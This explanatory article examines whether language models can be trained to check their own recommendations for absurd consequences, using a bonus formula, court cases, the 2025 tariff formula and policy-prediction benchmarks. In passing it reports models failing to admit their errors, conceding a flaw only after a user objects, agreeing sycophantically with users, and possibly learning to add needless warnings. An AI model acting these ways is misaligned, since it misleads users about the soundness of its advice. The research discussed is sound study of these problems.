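# Training AI models to catch absurd consequences of their own recommendations

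## How a recommendation can be tested by its consequences

People now ask language models for all kinds of recommendations, such as how to split a budget, which treatment to try, or what a tariff should be. A recommendation can sound reasonable and still have an absurd consequence, which is a result in some particular case that the person asking would immediately reject. A consequence check means working out what a recommendation implies in particular cases and looking for results that nobody should accept. Lawyers, mathematicians and programmers have long checked each other's proposals this way. A newer question is whether a language model can be trained to check its own recommendations.

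Suppose the owner of a chain of shops asks a model for a fair way to reward branches that grow. The model proposes $500 for each percentage point by which a branch's sales rose over the year:

bonus = $500 × 100 × (this year's sales − last year's sales) ÷ last year's sales

A branch that went from $2,000,000 to $2,200,000 grew by 10% and gets $5,000. Another branch opened on the last afternoon of December, sold $400 worth of goods before closing, and sold $300,000 worth in its first full year. Its sales grew by 74,900%, so the formula awards it $37,450,000, about 125 times everything it sold. Had it opened a day later, the owner would be dividing by zero. The arithmetic is right and rewarding growth is a sensible idea. The trouble is that last year's sales sit under the division sign, and for a new branch they can be close to nothing. (The American tariff formula of 2025, which four chatbots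 also proposed, was a ratio too.)

### One bad case is enough

The owner can reject the formula without checking the other branches. A general rule should give an acceptable result in every case it covers, so one unacceptable case shows that the rule needs changing. In *Can Language Models Falsify?*, Sinha, Goel and colleagues (2025) write a claim as a set of conditions H and a proposition P: for any input x, if H(x) is true then P(x) is true. A counterexample is an input x* for which H(x*) is true and P(x*) is false. For the bonus rule, H(x) means that x is a branch of the chain, and P(x) means that the owner could accept the bonus the formula gives it. A branch with negative sales would also get an unacceptable bonus, but it is not a counterexample, because (refunds aside) the chain has no such branch and H is therefore false.

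A counterexample doesn't show how much of the rule to discard. The owner could exclude branches less than a year old, cap the bonus, or pay 2.5 cents for each extra dollar of sales. With the last option, the old branch still gets $5,000 and the new one gets $7,490. Because this is a different rule, it needs its own check.

Judges have had this problem with statutes for centuries. In the U.S. Supreme Court case *United States v. Kirby* (1868), a Kentucky sheriff had arrested a mail carrier on a steamboat under a murder warrant. Prosecutors charged the sheriff under an act that punished anyone who knowingly and wilfully obstructed the mail. The Court held that the act did not apply to him, because courts should limit general terms that would otherwise lead to "injustice, oppression, or an absurd consequence". It cited a law of Bologna against drawing blood in the streets, which did not cover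 a surgeon who opened the vein of a man in a fit. It also cited an English statute that made breaking out of prison a felony. That statute did not apply to a prisoner who fled a fire, since "he is not to be hanged because he would not stay to be burnt". Manning (2003), in *The Absurdity Doctrine*, traces such cases to legislators' limited foresight, resources and time, which mean that their general language will sometimes produce results they did not anticipate.

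An unanticipated result can still be the right one. In *Griffin v. Oceanic Contractors, Inc.* (1982), the same court considered a statute that made shipowners who withheld a seaman's wages without sufficient cause pay him two days' wages for each day of delay. An employer had kept $412.50 from an injured welder who earned $101.20 a day. The trial court counted only the 34 days until he started another job, and set the penalty at $6,881.60. Counting every day until the employer paid, more than four years later, would have made it over $300,000. The employer called this absurd, but the court disagreed, 7 to 2, because Congress had wanted to deter late payment and had removed a ten-day cap on the penalty in 1898 and doubled the daily rate in 1915.

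So a penalty some 700 times the debt may be what a rule's drafters intended. A check that flags every large or odd number would have flagged this penalty too. Manning describes the absurd as what conflicts with a society's widely shared values, which is a better test than size, though a vaguer one. The $37 million bonus fails this test, but the $7,490 figure passes because the newcomer added more sales, even if the older branch may be annoyed to get less.

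### Three steps, each of which can fail

To catch the bonus problem before the owner does, a model has to pick a branch with almost no sales last year from all the branches it could test. It then has to recognise that the result is unacceptable, and either say so or revise the formula.

The success rates of the steps multiply. If a model produces the relevant case 80% of the time, recognises the problem in 60% of the cases it produces, and reports 90% of the problems it recognises, the owner hears about only 43% of the absurd consequences (0.8 × 0.6 × 0.9), even though each step succeeds more often than it fails. Perfect reporting would raise the total only to 48%, while raising recognition from 60% to 90% would raise it to about 65%. Anyone training a better check therefore needs to know the success rate of each step, because the overall rate doesn't show where the losses occur.

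There is some evidence on the separate steps. *Critical or Compliant?* (2025) suggests that models have trouble noticing omissions, such as a case that never comes up. When it tested models on flawed chains of reasoning, all of them found missing material the hardest kind of error to detect. For the last step, *MMPCBench* (2026), which tests whether models object to flawed inputs, scores a model's reasoning separately from its final response. In one configuration, the reasoning identified 54% of the errors and the final response, which is what the user normally acts on, identified 48%.

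Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, looked more closely at whether models report their errors. They gave small open models an arithmetic puzzle (combine four numbers to reach a target) and examined what followed a wrong attempt. The models nearly always reached a point in the response where an admission could begin (median probability 0.95), but whether an admission followed varied widely from one trained copy to the next. Even this experiment could not show whether a model that admitted nothing had failed to recognise its error or had recognised it without reporting it.

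### The cost of false alarms

A model that warned about every recommendation would catch every faulty one, but its warnings would help nobody. Suppose that 10 of 100 recommendations are faulty. A check that catches 70% of the faulty ones but also flags 20% of the sound ones would flag 7 faulty recommendations and 18 sound ones.

| | Warning | No warning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 7 | 3 | 10 |
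| Sound | 18 | 72 | 90 |
| Total | 25 | 75 | 100 |

Only 7 of the 25 warnings are right, or 28%. Most recommendations are sound, which is the main reason for the many false alarms, so the percentage depends heavily on how common faults are. If 50 in 100 recommendations were faulty, 35 of the same check's 45 warnings would be right. If one in 100 were faulty, about one warning in 30 would be right. A user who has looked into a dozen false alarms will probably stop reading the warnings and miss the correct ones too.

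A false-alarm rate of 20% is somewhat high but plausible. *Two Truths and A Lie?* (2026) had language models review written requirements for engineering projects. The median false-alarm rate was 9% when the models judged whether a requirement was complete, 17% for whether it was necessary, and 18% for whether it stated only one thing. It was zero on two other criteria.

The opposite pattern also occurs. *RPCBench* (2026) tested 11 models on 400 pairs of requests for recommendations. The two requests in each pair were alike except that one rested on a flawed premise. The models wrongly criticised 24 of 4,400 sound requests (0.55%) and caught 2,176 of 4,400 flawed ones (about 49%). If the table above used those rates, roughly nine in ten warnings would be right, but about half of the faults would be missed. Which of these checks is better depends on how much harm a missed fault would do.

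Reducing missed errors tends to increase false alarms. *Is this Citation on Point?* (2026) tested whether models could tell if legal citations supported the text they accompanied. A prompt that made the model rely more closely on the cited page caught more bad citations but also flagged more good ones. On the hardest examples, no model combined a high catch rate with few false alarms. *Critical or Compliant?* reports the same tradeoff for prompts aimed at omissions. A study's catch rate is therefore incomplete without its false alarm rate.

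### What settles whether a warning was right

To count false alarms at all, someone needs a way to tell a real and bad consequence from an imagined one.

The cleanest test is a computation or proof. Sinha and colleagues asked models for inputs that would break faulty computer programs. A script checked that each input obeyed the problem's rules, and the researchers then compared the faulty program's output with that of a correct one. This takes seconds and gives the same answer every time. In most practical matters, however, a computation shows only that the consequence is real. A calculator can confirm the $37,450,000, but it is a judgement that this is too much to pay one shop, even if nobody would dispute it.

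A recommendation can also be tested against records of what happened. *The Future of Facts* (Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre, 2026) could grade models on share prices and basketball scores because records of both exist. Grading models on the effects of policies is harder, because records exist only for policies that somebody tried, take years to accumulate, and do not by themselves show what would have happened without the policy.

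The remaining option is human judgement, which can address any question but takes the most time. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) needed more than 500 hours of expert work to grade 1,860 steps in 200 model-written solutions for *Hard2Verify*, a test of how well models check mathematical proofs. Mathematicians largely agree on what counts as a mistake, but judges can disagree about what counts as absurd. In *Griffin*, nine justices split seven to two over the same formula and the same $300,000.

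### How training enters

In reinforcement learning, the model writes answers, usually several to the same question. A program, a person or another model scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the model's internal numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many rounds this can change a model a great deal, but it reliably improves only what the score measures. Pandit and colleagues point out that much of open models' progress in mathematics came from tasks where a program can compare the final answer with a known one, and that a correct final answer can still be reached through wrong steps.

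When training doesn't score a behaviour, its frequency can vary widely between runs. Feng and colleagues repeated one training procedure 20 times, rewarding only success at a puzzle. By the end, the models solved between 34% and 49% of puzzles, but admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures. The use of a harmless phrase, "Thanks for the question," also varied, from 0 to 90% across runs, when no rule governed it. When a marker in the prompt determined whether to use the phrase, 19 of 20 runs followed the rule perfectly at the end of training. These were small models on a narrow task. In larger models, admissions and success at the puzzle both varied. Still, it would be unwise to assume that a model rewarded only for good recommendations will also give candid warnings.

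In preference training, someone reads two answers to the same question and marks the better one, and training makes the preferred answer more likely. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) explains that developers can first train a separate model to predict these choices and use its predictions as scores for reinforcement learning, or they can train on the pairs directly. Neither method uses the reason for the choice. Suppose one answer gives only the bonus formula, the other adds a warning about new branches, and the reader prefers the second. The model may learn to try the formula on new branches, or it may just learn to add warnings, which would raise its false-alarm rate along with its catch rate.

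A critic is a model that looks for faults in an answer, and it can be a copy of the model that wrote the answer. A verifier is a program, proof checker or trained model that decides whether an answer or a criticism is right. A model judge is a language model that grades other models' outputs in place of a person. These roles can overlap. Developers often have one model both write and criticise answers, although models often miss their own errors, and Tayal and colleagues report better results from dedicated critics.

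### Is it easier to find a fault than to avoid one?

Much of the hope for critics rests on the idea that checking a recommendation is easier than coming up with one. A bonus formula has to work for every branch, so a critic can show it is flawed by finding one branch where it fails. Similarly, anyone can check a completed sudoku in a minute or two, even one that took an hour to fill in. Computer scientists widely believe that for many problems finding a solution is inherently harder than checking one, but nobody has proved it, and whether it is true is known as the P versus NP question.

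Pandit and colleagues had three leading models of 2025 grade their own competition proofs. As expected, on nearly every problem, a model graded a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly. But a model that approved every step would score exactly as well at grading as at writing, so the result is less impressive than it sounds. Weak verifiers did approve almost everything.

Checking an answer can also be harder than producing one. Sinha and colleagues collected 324 wrong programs from programming contests. OpenAI's o3-mini had a contest rating that implied it could solve nearly half of the problems from scratch, yet it found an input that made the program fail for fewer than 9% of the wrong programs. The researchers had chosen subtle faults, favouring programs that had passed all of the contest's original tests and discarding those that random inputs could break. The models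 date from early 2025, so the 9% can't be used to judge current ones. The result does show that a model may be able to solve a problem but unable to say where someone else's solution fails. Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024) reviewed earlier research in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?* and concluded that recognising errors was easier than producing a correct answer only where checking was unusually simple. Their example is a list of politicians born in New York, which a model can check one name at a time.

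*Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) gives a general reason for the reversals. When a question has many correct answers, a writer needs only one and can avoid borderline cases. A verifier has to judge every answer it is given, including borderline ones. This is often true of recommendations. Anyone can write a bonus scheme that avoids absurd results by paying every branch $1,000, but checking whether someone else's four-page scheme goes wrong for any branch in any year may take far longer.

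## The 2025 tariff formula that four chatbots also proposed

On 2 April 2025, President Trump announced tariffs on nearly every country and held up a chart of them. One column listed the "tariffs charged to the USA" by each trading partner. The next listed the new American tariff, which was half that rate or 10%, whichever was higher. The first column puzzled economists. For example, it listed the European Union at 39%, but the EU's trade-weighted average tariff was about 2.7%.

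The journalist James Surowiecki worked out the formula behind these numbers the same evening. For each country, he divided the US goods deficit (imports from the country minus exports to it) by US imports from that country. *Did ChatGPT write US tariff policy?* (Washington Examiner, 2025) gives his example of Indonesia, where a deficit of $17.9 billion divided by imports of $28 billion makes 64%, the figure on the chart.

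The White House disputed this and published the formula it said it had used, which reduced to the same division. Meanwhile, people found that several chatbots also proposed the division when asked for an easy way to set tariffs. Unlike the invented bonus scheme, this was a rule that a government adopted and language models also recommended, and anyone can work out its results from public trade figures.

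### From a deficit to a tariff

The Office of the U.S. Trade Representative, in *Reciprocal Tariff Calculations*, looked for the tariff on each country that would bring American trade with that country into balance. Its formula uses five quantities:

- m is the value of American imports from the country.
- x is the value of American exports to it.
- Δτ is the change in the tariff rate on the country's goods.
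- ε is the elasticity of imports, or how strongly they respond to their price. At −4, a 1% rise in price cuts imports by 4%.
- φ is the pass-through, or the share of a tariff that shows up in import prices. At 0.25, a 20% tariff makes imports 5% dearer.

A tariff of Δτ raises import prices by φ × Δτ. The higher prices then change imports by ε × φ × Δτ × m, which is a negative amount. Trade balances when the remaining imports equal exports:

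m + (ε × φ × Δτ × m) = x

Solving for the tariff gives the published formula:

Δτ = (x − m) ÷ (ε × φ × m)

The office defined ε as negative and then gave its value as plain 4. The formula needs −4, because with a plus sign every country that sells more to America than it buys would get a negative tariff. With ε at −4 and φ at 0.25, their product is −1. Dividing by −1 only flips the sign, so both parameters drop out:

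Δτ = (m − x) ÷ m

This is Surowiecki's division.

Kevin Corinth and Stan Veuger, in the American Enterprise Institute's *President Trump's Tariff Formula Makes No Economic Sense* (2025), give the example of an invented country that sells the United States $100 million of goods and buys $50 million. The formula gives it a tariff of 50%. By the trade office's reasoning, that tariff raises the price of the country's goods by 12.5% (a quarter of 50%), and Americans then buy 50% less of them (four times 12.5%). Imports fall to $50 million, which balances trade. But the government charged only half the calculated rate, which would be 25% here and by the same reasoning would close only half the trade gap. The trade office doesn't mention the halving in its paper.

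For a real country, take Lesotho, which is small, poor and surrounded by South Africa. In 2024 it sold the United States $237.3 million of goods and bought $2.8 million, according to BBC News' *How jeans and diamonds pushed Lesotho to the top of Trump's tariffs* (2025). The deficit was $234.5 million, and 234.5 ÷ 237.3 is 98.8%. Half of that is 49.4%. The administration's figures were 99% and 50%, the second of which was the highest new tariff on any sovereign country. (Half of 99, rounded up, is 50.)

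### Where the odd results came from

Lesotho's rate comes from the ratio itself. The country's factories make jeans for brands such as Levi's and Wrangler, and an American law passed in 2000 let in some African goods tariff-free to help those economies grow. Lesotho sold America a lot of clothes and bought little in return. Under the formula, the resulting deficit counted as unfair trade. The calculation doesn't include any foreign tariffs, subsidies or regulations, so a country that sells to America and buys almost nothing back will get a ratio near 100% and a tariff near 50%, even if it puts no tariffs on American goods.

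The economist Robert Solow joked that he ran a chronic trade deficit with his barber, who "doesn't buy a darned thing from me". His example works as a counterexample to the formula, which would treat the barber as charging Solow a 100% tariff and recommend that Solow impose a 50% tariff on haircuts in response.

The formula produces negative tariffs for countries that buy more from the United States than they sell to it. If a country buys $100 million of American goods and sells only $1 million, the ratio is (1 − 100) ÷ 1, or −9,900%. Taken literally, this means that the United States should pay importers 99 times the price of the goods. The result is so extreme because the denominator is small, the same problem that broke the bonus scheme. The trade office set all negative rates to zero, so somebody had probably looked at the results for these countries and rejected them, but nobody made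 a similar correction to the highest rates.

The 10% minimum was a separate rule. Without it, 107 countries and territories would have faced a tariff of zero, according to the National Taxpayers Union's *How to Recalculate the Reciprocal Tariffs*. The trade office's paper suggested that a minimum might be needed to keep rates from differing too much and to discourage exporters from routing goods through a low-tariff country.

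This rule also explains the most widely mocked entry on the list, the Heard and McDonald Islands, an Australian territory with penguins and seals but no permanent human population. Somebody applied the minimum to a list of territories that included the islands. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick defended the entry in an interview that CBS News covered in *Howard Lutnick says AI wasn't used to calculate Trump's tariffs*. He argued that exporters could send goods through any place the list left out. The islands lie in rough seas far from shipping routes, so that risk was small. The entry was silly but harmless, because a tariff on a place that exports nothing costs nobody anything.

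Norfolk Island, another Australian territory, with 2,188 people, got a 29% tariff, while the rest of Australia got 10%. The 29% came from the ratio, but apparently also from bad data, since American import records had wrongly attributed some shipments to remote territories. Better records would have fixed Norfolk Island's rate, and a shorter list would have left out the islands inhabited only by penguins. Neither change would have helped Lesotho, whose figures were correct.

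### A parameter with the wrong value

The trade office took its pass-through of 0.25 from a study of the 2018–2019 tariffs on China by Alberto Cavallo, Brent Neiman and two colleagues. Neiman objected within days in an essay, *The Trump White House cited my research to justify tariffs* (The Salt Lake Tribune, 2025). The study found that a 20% tariff made American importers pay nearly 19% more, a pass-through of about 95%. It also found a much smaller effect on prices at two retailers, and the office cited that result instead. Neiman did not know how the office got from that result to exactly 25%.

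Corinth and Veuger had made the same point two days after the announcement. Since the formula multiplies φ by the response of imports to *import* prices, φ must also measure import prices. They put φ at 0.945, which makes ε × φ about −3.8 instead of −1 and shrinks every calculated rate to roughly a quarter of its size. Lesotho's tariff would fall from 50% to 13.2%, Cambodia's from 49% to 13% and Vietnam's from 46% to 12.2%. Of the 57 trading partners in their table, 45 would drop to the 10% minimum.

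A worked case exposes this error too. The invented country's balancing tariff was 50%. With the pass-through that the study measured, that tariff would raise prices by 47%, and at an elasticity of 4 imports would fall by 189%, which is impossible because they can't fall by more than 100%. But someone has to read the cited study first to know that 0.25 is wrong, because the list of tariffs doesn't reveal the error.

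A White House official replied anonymously four days later, and the American Enterprise Institute's *Trump's Tariff Formula Is Still Wrong* (2025) prints the reply in full. The official argued that retail prices are the right measure because nobody chooses between a BMW and a Chevy on wholesale prices. The official added that the office had been cautious in setting the elasticity at 4, because a value of 2 might be more reasonable and would have doubled the tariffs. The first argument would hold if ε also measured the response to retail prices, but the office's own paper defines it by import prices. The second argument is stronger, because the paper cites evidence for an elasticity near 2 in the long run. With an elasticity of 2 and the measured pass-through, Lesotho's tariff would be about 26%, half the announced rate and twice Corinth and Veuger's.

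These corrections divide every calculated rate by the same number, so the order of the list doesn't change and Lesotho stays at the top, ahead of China. Neiman also thought the whole approach was mistaken for other reasons. The formula assumes that a tariff on one country doesn't affect imports from any other country, which may be roughly true for a single small trading partner. When tariffs apply to every country at once, a high rate on Japanese car parts may move orders to Mexico.

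### What the chatbots answered

The writer Rohit Krishnan asked chatbots for "an easy way to calculate the tariffs" that would put the United States on an even playing field over trade deficits. ChatGPT proposed a "straightforward (if naïve) method", a tariff equal to the deficit as a share of imports. Krishnan reported on X that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude 3.7 and Grok gave the same answer.

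The Washington Examiner also quotes one answer from Claude and one from ChatGPT that instead divide the deficit by total trade (imports plus exports). This would lower Lesotho's figure only slightly, from 98.8% to 97.7%, but would cut the invented country's from 50% to 33%.

Preston repeated the test for The Verge in *Trump's new tariff math looks a lot like ChatGPT's*. Besides the prompts already circulating, Preston tried one that borrowed the trade office's language about driving bilateral deficits to zero. ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok all made the same basic suggestion. Grok and Claude even proposed halving the result, which Grok's answer described as "reasonable". When the prompt asked for a 10% baseline, the chatbots disagreed about whether to add it to the calculated rate.

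There is no evidence that officials asked a chatbot for the formula, and Lutnick denied that they did, though some people took the resemblance as proof. The formula had no obvious author. Stephen Miran, who chaired the Council of Economic Advisers, attributed it to "someone else in the administration", Kevin Hassett of the National Economic Council pointed to the trade office, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent denied any part in it. But officials have plenty of reasons to disown an unpopular formula. The trade adviser Peter Navarro had reportedly pushed for one based on deficits before the announcement, and dividing the deficit by imports is about the first thing anyone would try, so an official and a chatbot could arrive at it independently.

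The prompts were also responsible for much of the match. Most of them asked for something easy, which is close to asking for something crude. They named the deficit as the problem and tariffs as the cure. One widely shared prompt told the chatbot to set a minimum of 10%, so that part of the match came from the user. The Verge's second prompt took its wording from a document that already contained the formula. People also post the screenshots that match, so nobody knows how often the chatbots answered differently. The replications show only that several leading models of spring 2025 would recommend this rule to someone who asked in a natural enough way. Those models are now well out of date, and their answers are poor evidence of how a late-2026 model would answer the same question.

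### A general warning and a worked case

Preston found that all four chatbots mentioned tradeoffs or complications. ChatGPT's word "naïve" is a warning of sorts. Gemini went furthest, with a page of reasons why the approach might backfire. It warned that the real economic implications were "far more complex" and that many economists doubt whether tariffs can balance trade at all.

These warnings were correct. The doubt about tariffs even applies to the aim of the exercise, a problem nobody would find by inspecting the rates for particular countries. But the same warnings would apply equally to a much better tariff formula, or to this one with the pass-through corrected, so they don't help the user choose between formulas. They also can't be counted as false alarms, because no result would ever show them to be wrong.

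A consequence check on the formula could have begun without any data. Set exports to zero, and the ratio is 100% whatever the other country's policies are. Make imports very small, and a country in surplus gets a tariff of minus several thousand per cent. Set imports to zero, and there is no answer at all. After that comes the full list of trading partners, which takes a few lines of code. (Checking a rule by running it is also much easier than forecasting what a tariff would do to prices or jobs.) These are four of the results:

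| Partner | US imports | US exports | Deficit ÷ imports | Half | Announced |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lesotho | $237.3 million | $2.8 million | 98.8% | 49.4% | 50% |
| Cambodia | $12.7 billion | $321.6 million | 97.5% | 48.7% | 49% |
| China | $439 billion | $144 billion | 67.2% | 33.6% | 34% |
| Indonesia | $28 billion | $10.1 billion | 63.9% | 32.0% | 32% |

A chatbot could then have given a short, useful warning that the rule puts its highest tariff on Lesotho, a poor country with which the United States runs a trade deficit less than a thousandth the size of its deficit with China. The user could confirm this in a minute, see what causes it, and still decide to accept it.

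Computing's *White House appears to use AI in tariff rate calculations* describes a small test that came close to a check of this kind. The reporter left out the word "easy" and asked ChatGPT for "a specific calculation" that would even out trade deficits. ChatGPT gave a formula based on the deficit. When asked to work out rates for the EU, China and Cambodia, it found trade figures online and produced numbers close to those on the White House chart, including about 97% for Cambodia.

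The reporter had chosen the case and ChatGPT had calculated the 97% figure for Cambodia, so ChatGPT only had to recognise that the result was unacceptable and say so. According to the article, it conceded that its calculation was flawed only after the reporter pointed out the error. It then recommended looking at Cambodia's actual tariff schedules, which was good advice but came late. The concession doesn't show that the model had noticed the problem itself, since chatbots often agree with users who tell them they are wrong. This was a single conversation, but it suggests that getting a model to run its formula on real countries is not enough if the model doesn't then recognise an absurd result.

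The same is true of people. The White House ran the formula over the full list, and Trump held up a chart of the results. Officials could see the rates for Lesotho and Cambodia and published them anyway, either because nobody looked closely or because they found the rates acceptable. For someone who wants to balance trade with every country separately, a 50% tariff on Lesotho is severe but not absurd, like the penalty in *Griffin*. The claim that Lesotho charges 99% on American goods is easier to settle, because tariff schedules are public. A check of that column would have had a factual answer, which the administration would have found harder to dismiss.

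Lesotho remained under threat of the 50% rate until an order of 31 July 2025 cut it to 15%, according to Reuters' *Trump modifies tariff rate for Lesotho to 15% as small country reels* (2025). In February 2026 the Supreme Court ruled that the emergency-powers law behind the tariffs did not authorise them. On 20 February Trump ended the tariffs and imposed the temporary import surcharge now listed by the Office of the U.S. Trade Representative.

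## Predicting the measured effects of real policies

Working out what the tariff formula implied took only arithmetic. Most policies are harder to check because their results depend on how people respond, which has to be predicted. Economists have measured the effects of many real policies, so researchers can grade a model's predictions against those measurements.

In a study that Uri Gneezy and Aldo Rustichini published in 2000, six private daycare centres in Haifa, Israel, began fining parents who picked up their children late, while four others did not. Parents came late more often once the fine was in place, according to *A Fine Is A Price*, the Fines and Fees Justice Center's summary of the study. The usual explanation is that parents had felt bad about keeping the staff waiting, and that the fine turned lateness into something they could buy. This is a clear absurd consequence, because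 such a fine is meant to reduce lateness, and a manager who asks a chatbot how large a late fee should be would want to hear about it first.

### Forty policies and 8,000 answers

Yanjie He's *Thinking Fast, Thinking Wrong* (2026) includes the daycare fines in a test of 40 policies and events with published causal effects. The others range from minimum wage rises to the release of violent films, which reduced violent crime. The paper labels 13 of the 40 results obvious, 7 ambiguous and 20 counter-intuitive.

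In 27 cases, the model had to predict the direction of the effect. For the daycare case, it had to choose whether lateness would show an "increase", a "decrease" or "no significant change" if the centres had *not* introduced fines, and the right answer is "decrease". The other 13 cases were easier yes-or-no questions about a stated hypothesis.

The test covered four models: OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and GPT-4.1, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Sonnet 4. Each model answered every case under five prompts. The first prompt contained only the question. The second added a statement that the model was an experienced econometrician, the third a request for step-by-step reasoning, the fourth a template for listing causes before answering, and the fifth a claim that some analysts thought the policy had had no meaningful effect. Running each combination of model, case and prompt ten times produced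 8,000 trials.

The models were right in 79.6% of them. Step-by-step reasoning added 26.7 percentage points on the obvious cases but only 13.8 on the counter-intuitive ones. Taking the most common of the repeated answers barely helped, so the errors were mostly systematic, meaning that a model tended to repeat the same wrong answer. Asking a model again and looking for disagreement would therefore miss many of its mistakes.

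The false consensus reduced accuracy the most. In an earlier version of the paper, with 2,400 trials, accuracy fell from 84% with the bare question to 58% with the false consensus. On the direction questions alone, it fell to 38% (guessing would get 33%). A user who mentions in passing that experts see no problem may therefore get a much less accurate check.

He concludes that models know the relevant findings but cannot reason with them when the findings contradict intuition, and that step-by-step reasoning is often "slow talking" instead of slow thinking.

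### Were the surprising cases really harder?

The paper's figures give this conclusion limited support. On the direction questions, the models got 68.2% of the obvious cases right and 69% of the counter-intuitive ones. In the earlier version, they got 75.4% and 68.8% right, but that gap disappeared in the larger set of trials.

This format also had only eight counter-intuitive cases. Average accuracy was 38–39% on two of them, so it was about 79% on the other six, well above the figure for the obvious cases. Accuracy varied far more between models than between categories. GPT-5.2 got 94.5% on the counter-intuitive direction questions and GPT-4.1 got 43%, so the older model's low score did not reflect a general limit of language models, even in early 2026.

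The 13 yes-or-no questions are inconclusive because the correct answer to every one was "no", so a model that always said no would have scored 100%. The paper calls 12 of the 13 cases counter-intuitive.

The wording of the question may also cause errors. A model may know that the Haifa fines increased lateness but overlook the "not" in the question and answer "increase". The test counts this as a failure to overcome intuition. In the earlier version, when the right answer was "increase", three quarters of the errors were "decrease" rather than "no significant change". That pattern fits He's explanation, but it fits equally well with a model losing track of the question's direction. Such slips would also explain why the models did so poorly on results that were supposed to be obvious.

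The labels are not very reliable. He assigned them, and three annotators with backgrounds in economics, statistics and medicine then predicted the outcomes without seeing the answers. They got 63–65% right. Their agreement was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. The earlier version gives smaller school classes as its example of an ambiguous case, but the list of cases marks both class-size studies as obvious.

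Three findings still hold. Step-by-step reasoning helped less on the surprising cases, the same errors recurred, and a false claim in the prompt could change a model's answer. The last finding is probably the most useful.

Even the daycare result does not hold everywhere. A French city later fined late parents too, and lateness fell significantly. The city had involved parents and staff in designing the scheme, and the fines rose with the length of the delay and the parents' income. Predicting that fines will reduce lateness can therefore be reasonable, but a model needs information about the type of fine and the town.

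### Less famous studies and newer models

He chose studies prominent enough that models had probably read about them in training. *EconCausal* (Lee, Yun and colleagues, 2025) uses a broader set of 10,490 findings from 2,595 empirical studies later published in leading economics and finance journals. A model reads a description of the setting, a cause and an outcome, then classifies the study's reported effect as an increase, a decrease, not significant or mixed. The best of 19 models scored about 84%. GPT-5.2 scored about 73%, much lower than on He's prominent studies.

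The models did especially badly on studies that had found no significant effect, correctly predicting that result only 19% of the time. Some of those studies may have been too small to detect a real effect. Still, a model that often predicts effects where studies found none will tend to warn of consequences that don't happen.

Lee and colleagues also tested whether models adjust to a change of setting, which is the problem that the French fines pose. They gave each model the result of one study and asked it to predict the result of a related study elsewhere. When the two results differed, the known result misled the models, and their average accuracy was 44%, about 11.5 points lower than when they saw no related study. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the strongest model tested, still got 81% of these cases right.

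None of this shows how much the models remembered. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?* (Eva Vivalt, 2026) addressed this by using only results that appeared after each model's stated knowledge cutoff. Before an experiment, economists often register a plan describing what they will do and measure. Vivalt gave models these plans, but no web access, and asked how large each effect would be. The main sample had 1,459 questions from 36 papers, nearly all of them randomised experiments, with a few real policies such as school phone bans.

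Vivalt measured effects in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely an outcome normally varies, so that test scores and shop purchases can go on one scale. These are the average squared errors on the 862 questions recent enough for GPT-6 Astra, the newest model in the study:

| Forecast | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Always predict no effect | 0.040 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.035 |
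| GPT-5.1 | 0.030 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0.024 |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.023 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.023 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.021 |

GPT-6 Astra's squared error was 39% lower than that of a baseline that predicted the average effect from the other papers. Its median error was small, at 0.053 standard deviations, but the baseline's was only 0.082. The models had similar errors, except for GPT-5.1.

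Leakage is hard to rule out. Vivalt excluded papers whose findings had appeared earlier in talks, abstracts or news reports, and asked the models to flag any result they recalled. They flagged none from the remaining papers but some from the excluded ones, which suggests that the question can detect leakage. The models also still did better than the average after Vivalt removed up to half of the papers, starting with those that each model had forecast best.

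The models also gave a range for each forecast, meant to contain the result 80% of the time. For every model except GPT-5.1, the ranges contained the result 75–83% of the time, and forecasts with wider ranges tended to have larger errors. This may be more useful for a consequence check than a slightly smaller average error, because the width of the range can show the user which predictions are less reliable.

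Older models were worse at predicting the size of effects. Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, discusses a study led by Ashwini Ashokkumar that covered 70 American experiments. GPT-4 ranked the treatments well but predicted effects about twice as large as the real ones. Combining its forecasts with people's forecasts was more accurate than using either alone. In Vivalt's data, the lines relating forecasts to results had slopes of 0.86 to 0.90 for the three newest models, where 1 would be ideal.

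These results warrant caution for two reasons. First, the models generated 14,103 questions from the plans, but most did not match any one number in the finished papers, so the sample favours experiments that were easy to describe in advance. Second, few of the measured effects or forecasts went in an undesirable direction, so a model could have a low average error and still miss the occasional policy that backfires, which is what a consequence check is meant to find.

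### Listing effects that governments did not mention

All of these tests specify which outcome the model should consider. A government considering a tax cut has to come up with its own list of possible outcomes. *PPCR-IM* (Song and Li, 2026) presents a system to help with this. A language model proposes the policy's direct consequences, then the consequences of those, and so on, to a depth the user sets. The system merges branches that arrive at much the same effect, producing a graph in which one effect can have several causes.

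The system then compares the graph with a fixed list of 19 social and economic indicators, such as growth, employment and public debt. For each indicator, the language model decides whether the policy plausibly affects it, in which direction, and which parts of the graph support this answer.

Song and Li ran PPCR-IM on 1,027 policies, mostly from the United States, Japan and Europe. For each policy, they had one list of indicators the government had stressed and another of indicators experts considered materially affected. PPCR-IM found 90% of the indicators governments had stressed, while GPT 5.1, working directly from the policy text, found 85%. The difference was larger for relevant indicators that governments had not stressed, where PPCR-IM found 60% and GPT 5.1 found 35%. For example, PPCR-IM picked up the effects of tax and transfer policies on debt and the distribution of income.

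Finding nearly twice as many neglected effects may be real progress, but both percentages count only hits, so false alarms don't lower them. Suppose experts consider 9 of the 19 indicators relevant to a policy, and the government stressed 4 of those 9. A careful system that finds those 4 and 3 of the other 5, with no false alarms, scores 100% and 60%. A system that flags all 19 indicators without reading the policy scores 100% on both, despite ten false alarms. The paper's third score compares the system's coverage with the government's, and flagging more indicators can't lower that score either.

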